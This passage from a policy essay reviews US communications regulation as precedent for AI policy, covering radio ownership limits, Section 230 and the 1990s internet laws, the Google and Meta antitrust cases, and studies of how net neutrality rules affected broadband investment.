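The local limits of 1996 remain in place despite several attempts to change them. Congress requires the FCC to review its ownership rules every four years, and in December 2023 the agency kept all of them. Broadcasters sued, arguing that the FCC had ignored competition from digital media. In July 2025 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected two provisions on television but left the radio limits in place. The FCC (2025) then asked for comments on whether those limits still served the public interest.

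The NAB, the broadcasters' trade association, argued that the limits harm free local radio because stations now compete with streaming and technology companies for audiences and advertisers. The music-industry coalition MusicFIRST and the Future of Music Coalition asked the FCC to keep the limits on FM stations but took no position on AM (MusicFIRST and FMC, 2025). The National Association of Black Owned Broadcasters warned that ending the separate AM and FM limits could speed up consolidation and reduce minority ownership (reported in Keys, 2026, *FCC to eliminate radio station ownership rules in December*).

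The FCC plans to vote on December 17, 2026, on a draft order that would keep the current ownership limits as "baselines" and let a company exceed them if it showed that the additional stations would serve the public interest. The order would also abolish the separate AM and FM limits. Some broadcasters had hoped the FCC would drop the limits altogether. McLane (2026), in *FCC Will Vote on Ownership Rules in December*, calls the proposal almost certain to pass and expects it to make more mergers possible. In the draft, the FCC predicts a shift from AM to FM, according to Coats (2026) in *FCC Sees New Ownership Rules as Potential Lifeline for AM*. Langan (2026), in *Connoisseur to FCC on Radio Deal Criteria*, reported on December 3 that Connoisseur Media, a radio company that already has a waiver from the limits, wants the FCC to list competition from digital platforms among the factors it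 will weigh.

Competition from streaming is a better argument now than it was in 1996, and the studies of the merger wave cannot show how much power radio companies still have over advertisers. It is unclear how strictly the FCC would apply the new test. In November it let Draper Media own nine stations around Salisbury and Ocean City, Maryland, two more than the limit. Eight are FM stations, twice the number the rules allow there. Wilkinson Barker Knauer's *This Week at the FCC* (2026), a law firm's summary for broadcasters, reports that the agency cited the small audiences of two of the stations and Draper's record of expanding local news after earlier purchases. The FCC rejected a petition that warned of harm to smaller broadcasters in the market, saying it raised no specific issues with the deal.

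## Online commerce and platforms under the 1997 framework and Section 230

Supporters of a minimal AI law cite the early commercial internet more than any other precedent. They usually point to the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, a policy statement with no legal force that the Clinton administration published in July 1997. The binding rules came from Congress, which passed four laws between 1996 and 1998. Three shielded internet companies from lawsuits or taxes, and the fourth required them to get parents' permission before collecting data on children. American internet companies therefore grew under special rules, most of them favorable, rather than without rules.

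### What the Clinton administration proposed

The White House's *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* set out five principles. First, the private sector should lead, and governments should encourage industry to regulate itself where possible. Second, governments should avoid undue restrictions, including new taxes and tariffs. Third, where governments had to act, they should aim for a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple legal environment". Fourth, they should accept that rules written for telephones and broadcasting might not suit the internet, and revise or drop old laws that hindered it. Fifth, the law should be consistent worldwide, wherever the buyer and seller lived.

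Under the third principle, government was also to ensure competition, protect privacy and intellectual property, prevent fraud, foster transparency and help settle disputes. The administration said websites should tell people what information they collected and offer a meaningful choice about its use. It backed industry privacy codes but left room for government to step in where they fell short.

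Rinehart (2024), in *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed, and Not for the Better*, calls this approach "minimally viable regulation". Government starts with a few simple rules, adjusts them as problems appear, and leaves most issues to the courts. This is a fair description of the 1997 framework, but Section 230, which Congress had passed in 1996, kept many of those issues out of court.

### Public money and open telephone lines

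The framework reversed the administration's earlier position. In December 1992 Vice President-elect Al Gore had said the federal government should build the new high-capacity networks and then hand them over to industry. *Present at the Creation* (Simon 1998) attributes the change to the speed of events. The federal government had created ARPANET, the internet's original backbone, and its successor NSFNET, mainly for defense and scientific research. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, a government-funded European physics laboratory, and in 1993 a browser from the University of Illinois made it easy to use. By 1994 businesses were rushing online. Amazon and eBay both opened in 1995, two years before the framework.

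Most early users reached the internet over ordinary telephone lines, whose owners were common carriers. Hundt writes in the volume that Jamison edited that the FCC let internet companies use local lines without paying the Bells anything for them. As many as 5,000 local providers sprang up, and in December 1996 America Online (AOL) began selling unlimited access for $19.95 a month. Hundt thinks the Bells would otherwise have charged heavily for the lines, partly because email threatened their hopes for long-distance revenue. Light rules for websites thus depended on strict rules for telephone companies. (Whether broadband providers should carry the same duties became a separate fight.)

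### The four laws

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, addressed a problem that two court rulings had created. In a 1991 libel case, a federal court ruled for CompuServe, an online service that did not screen what users posted. In 1995, a New York court held that Prodigy, which did screen its message boards, could be liable for a user's post as a newspaper would be. An online service could therefore reduce its legal risk by not screening what its users wrote.

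Section 230 protects online services that remove material in good faith. Under Section 230, a service is also not the publisher of what other people post on it. In April 1995, an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran was soon getting an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL removed the first advertisement, but others followed. Zeran sued AOL for acting too slowly, and in 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred the claim even though he had told the company about the posts. A newspaper that kept printing such an advertisement after a warning could have faced damages.

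Section 230 does not protect material that a company creates itself, and it has never applied to federal crimes or intellectual property. For copyright, Congress provided weaker protection in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. A website that hosts users' files is protected from damages for their copyright violations only if it promptly removes infringing material after a notice and bars repeat offenders. Under a similar rule, AOL would have had to act promptly on Zeran's warnings to keep its protection.

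The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states and cities for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access or special taxes on online sales. Congress renewed the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, enacted the same month, required websites to get parental consent before collecting data from a child under 13. Congress was responding to a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) survey from earlier in 1998, which found that 89% of websites aimed at children collected personal information, while fewer than 10% gave parents any control over it.

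All four laws set national rules, and Section 230 and the children's privacy law override state laws that conflict with them. But Congress has passed no general privacy law for adults and has not stopped states from passing their own. About twenty states have done so, beginning with California in 2018, and companies now complain about the resulting patchwork.

### How much of the growth came from light rules?

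American technology companies have been very successful. In 1990, IBM was the only computer company among the ten most valuable public companies, according to figures Hundt cites. In January 2026, the seven most valuable were all American technology companies, together worth $21.7 trillion.

But only three of the seven, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Meta, are mainly internet platforms, and they account for $8.2 trillion, or 38% of the total. Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft and Broadcom mostly sell chips, devices and software. The internet increased demand for those products, but liability for users' posts matters much less to their makers. The R Street Institute's $2.6 trillion figure for the digital economy has a similar problem, because the government measure it comes from also includes hardware and telephone service.

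The comparison with Europe is also less clear than Cruz and other supporters of light-touch rules suggest. In 2000 the European Union adopted its own liability shield, which protects a website from claims over users' material unless it knows about the material and fails to act, similar to the American rule for copyright. American companies also had a huge market with one language and far more venture capital. Europe fell behind in computers and software too, where platform rules can't explain much. China further complicates the claim that light-touch rules drive growth, because Tencent and Alibaba became giants under a government that holds platforms responsible for what users post, although they were also protected from American rivals.

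In *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), the law professor Anupam Chander argues that legal differences were nonetheless decisive. American judges and legislators reduced companies' exposure to claims over speech, copyright and privacy, while those in Europe and Asia left entrepreneurs facing serious legal risk. Chander's account explains well how particular American companies survived lawsuits, but as legal history it can't separate the effect of law from that of the other advantages.

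The clearest statistical evidence concerns privacy. In *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising* (2011), Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker used surveys of 3.3 million people to compare how many said they would buy a product among those who had and had not seen a banner advertisement for it. After European countries restricted the tracking of web users, banner advertisements there lost much of their effect compared with advertisements elsewhere. The loss was greatest on general sites such as news, where advertisers can't tell much about readers from the page. This is good evidence that lighter privacy rules raised the income of American websites, though the study did not measure the value of the privacy that Europeans kept.

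*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a larger effect from Europe's stricter 2018 privacy law. About a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared, and the rate of new apps halved in the following quarters. The law affected apps worldwide if they had European users, so the study had no unaffected group for comparison and relied on the timing of the changes.

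Online stores also had a tax advantage, which came mainly from a 1992 Supreme Court ruling rather than the 1998 act. Under the ruling, states could not make a seller collect sales tax unless it had a physical presence there. Many of Amazon's customers therefore paid no sales tax, while customers of a local shop did. *Can Taxes Shape an Industry?* (2018), by Brian Baugh, Itzhak Ben-David and Hoonsuk Park, followed households as individual states got Amazon to start collecting the tax. Purchases from Amazon fell by about 9%, and some of the spending moved to competitors. The advantage had increased Amazon's sales, but part of the gain came from other stores and state treasuries.

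### A court ruling as a test of liability rules

Section 230 took effect nationwide at once, leaving no group of American websites without it for comparison. Josh Lerner of Harvard Business School found a better natural experiment in copyright law. In August 2008 a federal appeals court in New York ruled for Cablevision, a cable company that wanted to record programs for its customers on its own computers instead of on a box in the home. Television and film companies had argued that Cablevision would be making illegal copies, but the court held that the customers made the copies. The ruling reduced the legal risk for any business that stores people's files remotely.

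Lerner compared venture capital investment in cloud computing companies in the United States and Europe before and after the ruling. In a 2011 study supported by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, he estimated that the decision brought American cloud companies an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion in investment over two and a half years. Lerner and Greg Rafert reported the same range in a later version, *Lost in the Clouds*.

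This is the best available evidence that liability rules affect investment in internet companies. It relies on the assumption that American and European investment would otherwise have moved together, which the timing makes doubtful. Lehman Brothers collapsed six weeks after the ruling, and the financial crisis may have affected venture capital differently on the two continents. Amazon had started renting out computing power in 2006, so American cloud companies may have been about to grow faster anyway. The ruling directly bound federal courts in only three states, although the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2009.

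Even if the estimate is right, it covers a narrow question. The court clarified who was responsible for a copy but did not excuse companies from harm they knew about. Investors may have valued the certainty as much as the lighter liability. Lerner also did not subtract any losses to the television and film companies.

Thierer cites a January 2026 study by the same trade association, which estimated that repealing Section 230 would cost investors at least $2.2 trillion, or 3.8% of the value of the S&P 500 index of large companies. Some of that forecast loss would be compensation to people the platforms had harmed, which is a cost to investors but not to the country as a whole.

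The growth claim is plausible for online platforms, because looser privacy rules, tax advantages and clearer liability all seem to have brought them revenue or investment. None of the studies supports the much larger claim that the policies of the 1990s caused American leadership in technology. Public research and regulated telephone lines also contributed much to that leadership.

### Google, Meta and the antitrust cases

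The framework rested on the assumption that competition and consumer choice would shape the market. Hundt recalls that officials expected the low cost of publishing to keep any company from dominating the internet, and that they underestimated how much a network gains as people join it. A network of 10 people has 45 possible pairs, while a network of 100 has 4,950. A newcomer with a slightly better product therefore has little to offer until users' friends have moved too. By Hundt's figures, 84% of American adults now use YouTube, which Google owns, and 71% use Facebook.

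Search is even more concentrated. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google held 89% of the general search market in 2020, which alone gives an HHI of about 7,900. He ruled that the company had illegally protected its monopoly by paying device makers and phone carriers to make it the default search engine. Apple received an estimated $20 billion in 2022, according to Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*. (Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government.)

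In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default placement, partly because AI companies had begun to compete with search. He did bar exclusive deals and order Google to share some search data with rivals. Both sides have appealed. Google argues that it competed on the merits, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The states want a ban on the payments because otherwise, they argue, Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Justice Department and Google asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, more than six years after the case began.

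Google lost a second antitrust case, over the tools that websites use to sell advertising space. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had forced publishers to use its software to get access to its advertising exchange. But in September 2026 she declined to break up the business, calling a breakup "neither realistic nor needed" (TechSpot, *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*). She instead ordered Google to make its products work closely with those of rivals, which the Department of Justice (2026) described as substantial relief. The department's lawyers had warned during the trial that Google could still manipulate the algorithms in ways too difficult to detect, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026).

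The FTC did worse against Meta. It had let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, then sued in 2020 to undo both purchases. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the case after a trial in 2025 because he found that Meta was not a monopoly. The FTC has appealed, as MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports. The case depends largely on how the market is defined, and the FTC counts only services for keeping up with friends and family. Meta replies that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, so it competes with video apps such as TikTok.

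The government has failed three times to break up a big technology company, although trials against Amazon and Apple are still ahead, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Investors don't seem to fear the remedies. Alphabet's shares rose 45% in the year after the search decision, though enthusiasm for its AI products probably explains much of the rise.

Jamison does not consider such size a problem. He thinks a company that grows to an unprecedented scale without government favors does so because customers chose it. The Meta ruling supports him, since TikTok attracted an enormous audience despite Facebook's head start. Google also won its early lead with a better search engine, but the courts in the search and advertising cases found that it later kept its position partly by means other than quality. It is also hard to argue that these companies grew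 without government favors, because they had a statutory shield from lawsuits that newspapers, their main competitors for advertising, never had.

### Privacy under self-regulation

Simon, a retired IBM executive, recalls that companies at first thought self-regulation meant they should keep developing and selling products, while the administration expected them to protect privacy and control objectionable content. By 1998, 39 companies and 12 trade associations had formed the Online Privacy Alliance to coordinate their codes of conduct. Although Simon favored private leadership, he thought these efforts were only a beginning and would need a way to punish violators.

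The FTC measured the results in *Privacy Online*, its May 2000 report to Congress. In a random sample of busy commercial websites, 88% had posted some statement about privacy, compared with 14% in its 1998 survey, which sampled sites differently. But the sites often promised little in these statements. The FTC looked for four practices: telling people about data collection, giving them a choice, letting them see their data and keeping it secure. Only 20% of the sites that collected personal information followed all four even in part, compared with 42% of the most popular sites. Just 8% of the random sample had joined a program that certified their privacy practices.

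The FTC's commissioners voted three to two that self-regulation was not enough and asked Congress for a privacy law. A new chairman, Timothy Muris, dropped the request in 2001 and promised more enforcement under existing law, and Congress did not pass a general privacy law. Self-regulation had quickly produced written policies, but companies wrote them while Congress was threatening to legislate, so they were not purely voluntary. The FTC could punish companies that broke their promises, as it did in 2019 when it fined Facebook $5 billion, but it had much less power over companies that made no promises.

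### What platforms spend on safety

Large platforms spend heavily on safety. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the Senate in January 2024 that the company had about 40,000 people working on safety and security and had spent around $5 billion on it in the previous year. That was nearly 4% of its revenue. Section 230 did not require this spending, so advertisers, users and public pressure evidently give companies some reason to act. But Meta decides what to count, and the total includes security measures that any company would need.

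Those incentives can also weaken when a company changes hands. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company cut its trust and safety staff by 30%, including 80% of the engineers on it, Australia's online safety regulator reported in 2024. Many advertisers left, but the company did not reverse the cuts. The figures are public because Australian law let the regulator demand them. The United States had no comparable law.

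Internal Meta documents show the limits of voluntary spending more directly. In *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (2025), Reuters reported that Meta had estimated in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. In early 2025, the managers who vetted suspicious advertisers could not take any action that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue. This limit is a clear example of a company weighing its own costs against harm that fell mostly on other people.

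Since 2018, Germany has threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they repeatedly fail to remove illegal posts. Rafael Jiménez-Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz compared towns where people used far-right social media more or less, before and after the law. They found that online posts became less hateful and that attacks on refugees fell by about 1% more in towns with one standard deviation more far-right social media use. The effect on violence is small, and the study does not establish how many lawful posts the platforms removed. But the results suggest that platforms had been doing less than they could before they faced these fines.

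### The sex-trafficking exception

Congress narrowed Section 230 once, in April 2018. The new law, FOSTA, let states and victims pursue websites over sex trafficking and created a federal crime of running a site to promote prostitution. GAO reported in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that by March 2021 federal prosecutors had used the new crime once, and no victim had won damages under the civil provision attached to it. Prosecutors told GAO they had succeeded with older charges such as racketeering and money laundering.

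Section 230 had never blocked federal criminal charges, and the FBI seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex advertisements, five days before the president signed FOSTA. Afterward the advertising moved to smaller sites, many of them abroad, where investigators found it harder to get evidence. FOSTA is therefore weak evidence that more liability makes people safer. It is also a poor test of broader reform, because it targeted sites whose owners often wanted the illegal business, and mainstream companies reacted mostly by closing services, as Craigslist did with its personal advertisements.

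### Hundt and Thierer on Section 230

Hundt now regrets the law. He writes that social media companies escaped the role that newspaper editors and broadcasters had played, and that lawsuits or social pressure might otherwise have forced them to take it on. He thinks Congress should have repealed Section 230 or, better, given the FCC power over the companies' algorithms. At the least, he thinks Congress should require the companies to protect children.

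Thierer calls Section 230 the foundation of American success in digital technology. Without it, he argues, small companies would have faced the threat of lawsuits and regulators in every state, and people would have had fewer places to speak. He has a good point about small companies, because a website with three employees can't check every post, and the cost of defending one lawsuit might close it even if it won.

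The copyright shield is useful evidence in this dispute because it applied to the same companies and came with conditions. YouTube and many others grew very large even though they had to remove infringing videos after a notice, so conditional liability did not prevent growth. But companies also removed material they did not need to. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, a 2016 study by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, found that nearly 30% of a large sample of removal requests were questionable. A similar system for defamation or harassment would probably produce more mistakes, since it is harder to judge whether a post is false than whether a song is a copy. A conditional shield would have helped Zeran, but it would also have led companies to remove some lawful speech, and no study shows how much.

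### The 2026 verdicts over harm to minors

Plaintiffs have recently gotten around Section 230 by suing over the design of platforms instead of particular posts. In a Los Angeles trial that began in early 2026, a young woman known as K.G.M. argued that features such as endless scrolling and autoplay had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, including punitive damages.

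A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law, in a case accusing it of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. Supporters of the safety claim can cite both verdicts as proof that general law works without a special regulator, though the verdicts came three decades after Section 230 passed and the New Mexico penalty was less than a day's revenue for Meta. Both companies contested the findings, and higher courts may decide that some design claims are really complaints about users' posts.

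States are legislating before the appeals are decided. In September 2026 California enacted 13 laws on children's online safety, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). One bars platforms from giving users under 16 autoplay, personalized feeds and other features it defines as addictive. Another requires companion chatbot companies to have crisis protocols, parental controls and outside audits of child safety. The law on addictive features works around Section 230 much as K.G.M.'s lawyers did, by targeting how the product works rather than what users post.

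## Broadband with and without common-carrier rules, 2002–2025

An American internet provider's status as a common carrier depends on which of two definitions in the Communications Act fits its service. The FCC switched definitions in 2015, 2017 and 2024, although the service had hardly changed. Economists have used the first two switches to test whether lighter rules raise investment. The 2017 switch also left states free to write their own rules, which its supporters did not want.

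### One label and its consequences

Under the Act, a telecommunications service carries the data customers choose to wherever they send it, without changing it. An information service lets customers store, process or retrieve information. Internet access has features of both, since a provider carries its customers' data but also, for example, looks up website addresses for them. However, the Act does not allow a service to be classified as both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025). Companies that sell telecommunications services are common carriers under Title II, while the FCC has much less power over those that sell information services.

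Most of the dispute has been about net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should treat all lawful traffic alike. Strict neutrality rules bar a provider from blocking or slowing websites or selling them faster delivery. In 2014, a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC could not impose such rules on companies it had not classified as common carriers, so the rules came to depend on that classification.

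| Date | Decision | Label for broadband |
|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | FCC classifies cable companies' broadband | Information service |
| August 2005 | FCC does the same for telephone companies' broadband | Information service |
| February 2015 | FCC reclassifies all broadband and adopts neutrality rules | Telecommunications service |
| December 2017 | FCC votes to repeal the 2015 decision, with effect from June 2018 | Information service |
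| April 2024 | FCC votes to restore the 2015 rules | Telecommunications service |
| January 2025 | Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, strikes down the 2024 decision | Information service |

The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's 2002 decision in the 2005 case Brand X. The Court found the Act ambiguous, and courts at that time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The same reasoning allowed later commissioners to adopt the opposite reading. The FCC's August 2005 decision also ended telephone companies' duty to carry rival internet providers on their lines.

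Mondaq's *Why the FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down* recounts that the FCC adopted voluntary neutrality guidelines in 2005 instead of binding rules. In 2008 it tried to enforce them against Comcast, which had been slowing file-sharing traffic, but lost in court. In December 2010 it wrote binding rules without reclassifying broadband, and the 2014 ruling struck down most of them.

In its 2015 decision, the FCC waived most of Title II, including advance control of prices and the duty to lease lines to rivals. The 2017 repeal kept a requirement that providers disclose how they manage traffic, according to Justia's *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC* (2019). Studies of the two decisions therefore compare fairly light rules with lighter ones, and provide little evidence about the effect of full utility regulation.

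The 2024 rules never took effect. In June of that year the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law, and in August the Sixth Circuit suspended the rules. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit held that internet providers plainly offer a "capability" to reach information, which makes broadband an information service regardless of the FCC's interpretation. Supporters of the rules decided not to take the case to the Supreme Court. Unless Congress acts, the FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating home or mobile broadband, according to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025).

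### Why the rules could raise or lower investment

Broadband providers would like to charge websites for faster delivery as well as households for access, and they argue that the extra income would lead them to build more. But a provider that can sell priority may also gain from leaving its network congested. Suppose a video company pays a provider $1 million a month for priority because its films stall on busy evenings. If the provider adds enough capacity to end the stalling, the video company has no reason to keep paying.

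In economic models, net neutrality rules can raise or lower broadband investment. *Net neutrality and high-speed broadband networks* (Briglauer, Cambini and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which a monopoly provider invests more if it may charge websites. When providers compete in that model, the effect of these charges on investment depends on whether websites value extra users more than users value extra websites. Title II raised a separate worry that the Federal Communications Commission, which had waived price control, could later impose it.

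### Spending before and after the rules

Broadband companies' capital expenditure fell from $78 billion in 2014 to $77.5 billion in 2015 and $74.8 billion in 2016, according to USTelecom. The economist Hal Singer found a drop of $3.6 billion, or 5.6%, between 2014 and 2016 in a smaller group of companies. Hooton's 2019 study, *Testing the economics of the net neutrality debate*, notes that AT&T accounted for 93% of the drop in Singer's figures, and only after Singer had left out some of AT&T's spending.

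Free Press, an advocacy group that favors neutrality rules, compared the two years after the 2015 decision with the two years before and found a 5.3% increase in investment. *Net neutrality's effect on investment*, from the R Street Institute, argues that the increase becomes a decline after adjusting for inflation. Its more basic objection is that neither comparison shows what companies would have spent without the rules. Singer largely agreed, telling the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, in 2018 that "it's hard to say" whether Title II had caused the fall.

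Companies' statements to investors don't establish whether the rules reduced investment. AT&T's chief executive said in December 2015 that the new rules would not change the company's plans to expand its network, but later said the rules could suppress investment. R Street notes that providers' formal statements to investors listed Title II as a significant long-term threat.

The figures after the repeal are no clearer. Quartz's *Researcher says the FCC's central argument for repealing net neutrality* reported that USTelecom claimed vindication when its spending total rose from $72 billion in 2017 to $75 billion in 2018. Inflation accounts for more than half of that 4% rise. Congress had also just cut the corporate tax rate and let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment at once. And USTelecom had earlier put 2017 spending at $76.3 billion, so its revision to the 2017 figure was larger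 than the increase it reported. *Internet Providers Are Investing Less Despite Net Neutrality's Death* (Meyer, 2019) reported that spending by the four largest providers slipped from $57.1 billion to $56.9 billion in 2018, though the repeal was in force for only about half of that year.

The FCC also pointed to a drop in the number of people gaining access to fixed broadband for the first time, from 29.9 million between 2012 and 2014 to 13.5 million in the next two years. The Center for Public Integrity found a simpler explanation, that providers had already wired the places that were easiest to serve. Newly served areas averaged 4,467 people per square mile in the earlier period and 1,593 in the later one. Federal grants for rural networks had also fallen sharply. In Anza, a mountainous part of southern California, no commercial company offered fixed broadband under either set of rules.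 The local electric cooperative eventually built a fiber network with state money.

### Studies with a comparison group

George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a think tank that generally opposes heavy telecommunications regulation, compared telecommunications investment with investment in selected other industries, using data from 1980 to 2016. He dated the effect from 2010, when the FCC first considered Title II, because companies plan for rules they expect. He estimated that the threat and later adoption of Title II reduced investment by $160 billion to $210 billion between 2011 and 2015.

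Ford's estimate comes to $32 billion to $42 billion a year, which is large next to USTelecom's average of about $69 billion a year for 2009–2013, even if Ford's industry data cover more companies. The 2010 date is also a problem, because other industries were then recovering from a deep recession. If they rebounded faster than telecommunications for any reason, Ford's method would count the difference as harm from Title II. The rules that the FCC adopted that December did not use Title II.

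Thomas Hazlett and Joshua Wright used a simple regression on American broadband investment from 1996 to 2014 and also found that regulation reduced it. Briglauer and colleagues note that the study has no strategy for separating the effect of the rules from other causes. Its data also end before the 2015 decision, so it can only be evidence about earlier changes. In 2017 the FCC nonetheless said this study and Ford's controlled most carefully for other factors. In 2023, under a Democratic majority, the FCC called its earlier conclusion "unsubstantiated" (Fruits 2023, *An Inconvenient Truth*).

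Hooton used company filings from early 2009 to late 2018 to test how the 2015 decision affected investment. He used difference-in-differences to compare telecommunications companies with all other companies, whose investment had previously moved in a similar way. He measured capital spending that companies had incurred but not yet paid for, to capture new decisions rather than old commitments. He estimated that the 2015 rules reduced this spending by $4.4 million per company per quarter, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. He got similar results when he moved the start date six months earlier or later.

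Hooton concluded that the rules had no impact, but his data are too imprecise to establish that. Only 270 of the 8,913 observations came from telecommunications companies, or about seven a quarter. The margin of error on the $4.4 million runs from a fall of about $98 million to a rise of about $90 million, while the average telecommunications filing reported $61 million, so the data can't rule out a large effect in either direction. Unpaid bills are also an odd measure of investment, since they leave out equipment bought and paid for in the same quarter. Hooton worked for the Internet Association, a trade group for web companies, many of which wanted neutrality rules.

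Share prices should react to regulation faster than construction budgets do. According to Hooton's review of earlier research, Robert Crandall found that the 2015 rules hurt the shares of just three telecommunications companies, and only briefly. An earlier study by Ford and colleagues found that providers' shares fell in May 2010 in response to news about regulation.

Briglauer and colleagues compared 32 mostly rich countries from 2000 to 2021, which avoided the problem of studying a single national rule. They counted new fiber connections, including those that use old copper or cable for the last stretch, and adjusted for factors such as interest rates, wages and competition from mobile networks. They estimated that after a country adopted neutrality rules, it added 22–25% fewer connections than it would have without them. The effect appeared a year after adoption.

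This is the strongest evidence that neutrality rules slow construction, but the comparison is fragile. Thirty of the 32 countries adopted rules at some point, many of them together under a 2015 European Union law. Only Australia and New Zealand never did, and both governments were paying for national fiber networks in the same years. Fiber construction also slows once most homes have fiber. The main result is significant only at the 10% level in the paper's table, although the text gives 5%, and an alternative method produced much larger effects, of 43–58%. The paper also acknowledges that it did not measure any benefit to websites or their users.

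### Why the results differ

The studies measure different things. If a provider spends $1 billion on more capacity for existing customers, USTelecom's spending total rises but Briglauer's count of connections doesn't. If fiber becomes cheaper to lay, connections can rise while spending stays flat. Spending totals also depend on which companies are included. Investment in 2017 grew by 14% in one count of 13 large providers, but by 2% in USTelecom's figures at the time.

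The choice of dates matters at least as much. Ford dates the effect from 2010 and Hooton from April 2015. USTelecom credits the growth of 2017 to the coming repeal, but Hooton counts nearly all of that year as under the rules, so the same increase supports opposite conclusions. It is reasonable to include expectations because networks take years to plan, but a researcher then has to decide when companies began to expect a rule, and can choose a date that gives the desired answer.

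Later investment figures provide a rough check on Ford's view that the threat of Title II is enough to reduce investment. In July 2021, President Joe Biden urged the FCC to restore the rules, yet USTelecom's total rose from $79.4 billion in 2020 to $102.4 billion in 2022, or about 14% after inflation. The pandemic had raised demand for home internet, and mobile companies were building 5G networks, so the threat may still have reduced investment somewhat, even though it evidently did not prevent a boom.

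The choice of control group explains much of the remaining disagreement. Ford used a few selected industries, Hooton used the whole economy, and Briglauer and colleagues used other countries. None of these faced the same technology and competition as American broadband companies. The American data are too noisy to show an effect of a few percent, and they give little support to one as large as Ford estimated. Neutrality rules may have slowed construction somewhat, but removing them in 2017 did not produce the clear rise in investment that supporters of repeal had predicted.

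### How much choice households have

Singer thought the FCC should have looked at whether a second provider entered a community, and by that measure competition grew under Title II. The share of Americans with at least two wired providers of 25 megabits per second rose from about a third at the end of 2014 to more than half at the end of 2016, according to an analysis by Free Press. Telephone companies upgraded their lines because they were losing customers to faster cable service. But the FCC's data overstated choice, because they counted everyone in a census block as served if a provider could reach one home there. In 2024 the FCC raised its standard for fast service to 100 megabits per second, which many upgraded telephone lines could not reach.

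Fixed wireless service, which connects a home through a mobile company's towers, has changed the market more than any FCC decision on broadband's common-carrier status. T-Mobile and Verizon together had about 11 million fixed wireless customers at the end of 2024. Comcast and Charter, the two largest cable companies, together lost roughly 900,000 broadband customers that year, though the end of a federal subsidy for low-income households caused some of the losses. Because fixed wireless uses spare capacity on mobile networks, companies limit sales where their towers are busy. The service is also usually slower than cable or fiber.

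Satellite service matters most in places like Anza. Starlink, owned by SpaceX, had more than two million American customers by mid-2025 and can serve almost any home with a clear view of the sky. But it usually costs more than fixed wireless, and customers in the area below each satellite share its capacity.

Much of this growth came after the repeal, but there is little reason to credit the repeal for it. Fixed wireless depended on 5G equipment and spectrum that the FCC had auctioned, and Starlink depended on cheaper rockets. As in mobile service, the government helped competition most by supplying spectrum. Blair Levin, a former FCC official who advises investors, favored rivalry over regulation because "competition builds the upgrades."

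### How the FCC lost its power to stop state rules

When the FCC repealed its neutrality rules, it also tried to ban any state or local requirement stricter than the new federal policy. It made two main arguments for its power to do so. First, it argued that a provider can't separate traffic within a state from traffic between states, because a single web page may draw on computers in several of them, so any state's rules would in practice govern interstate traffic. Second, the Act forbids states to enforce a Title II duty that the FCC has waived. The FCC argued that it would be strange if states could impose the same duty after the FCC had found that it did not apply in the first place.

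In Mozilla v. FCC, decided in October 2019, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the repeal but threw out the ban on state rules. An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. By moving broadband out of Title II, the FCC had given up its authority to regulate providers as common carriers, and with it the power to displace state rules of that kind. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *D.C. Circuit Upholds FCC Deregulation of Broadband Service* (2019) calls this the "fatal flaw" in the FCC's approach.

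Judge Stephen Williams dissented from this part of the ruling. He thought it was paradoxical that the FCC could protect strict national rules from state interference but not light ones. He argued that the FCC could still return broadband to Title II, and that an agency does not lose a power by choosing not to use it. This objection was strong in 2019, but the Sixth Circuit's ruling has since weakened it, because on that court's reading the FCC never had the power to treat broadband as a common-carrier service.

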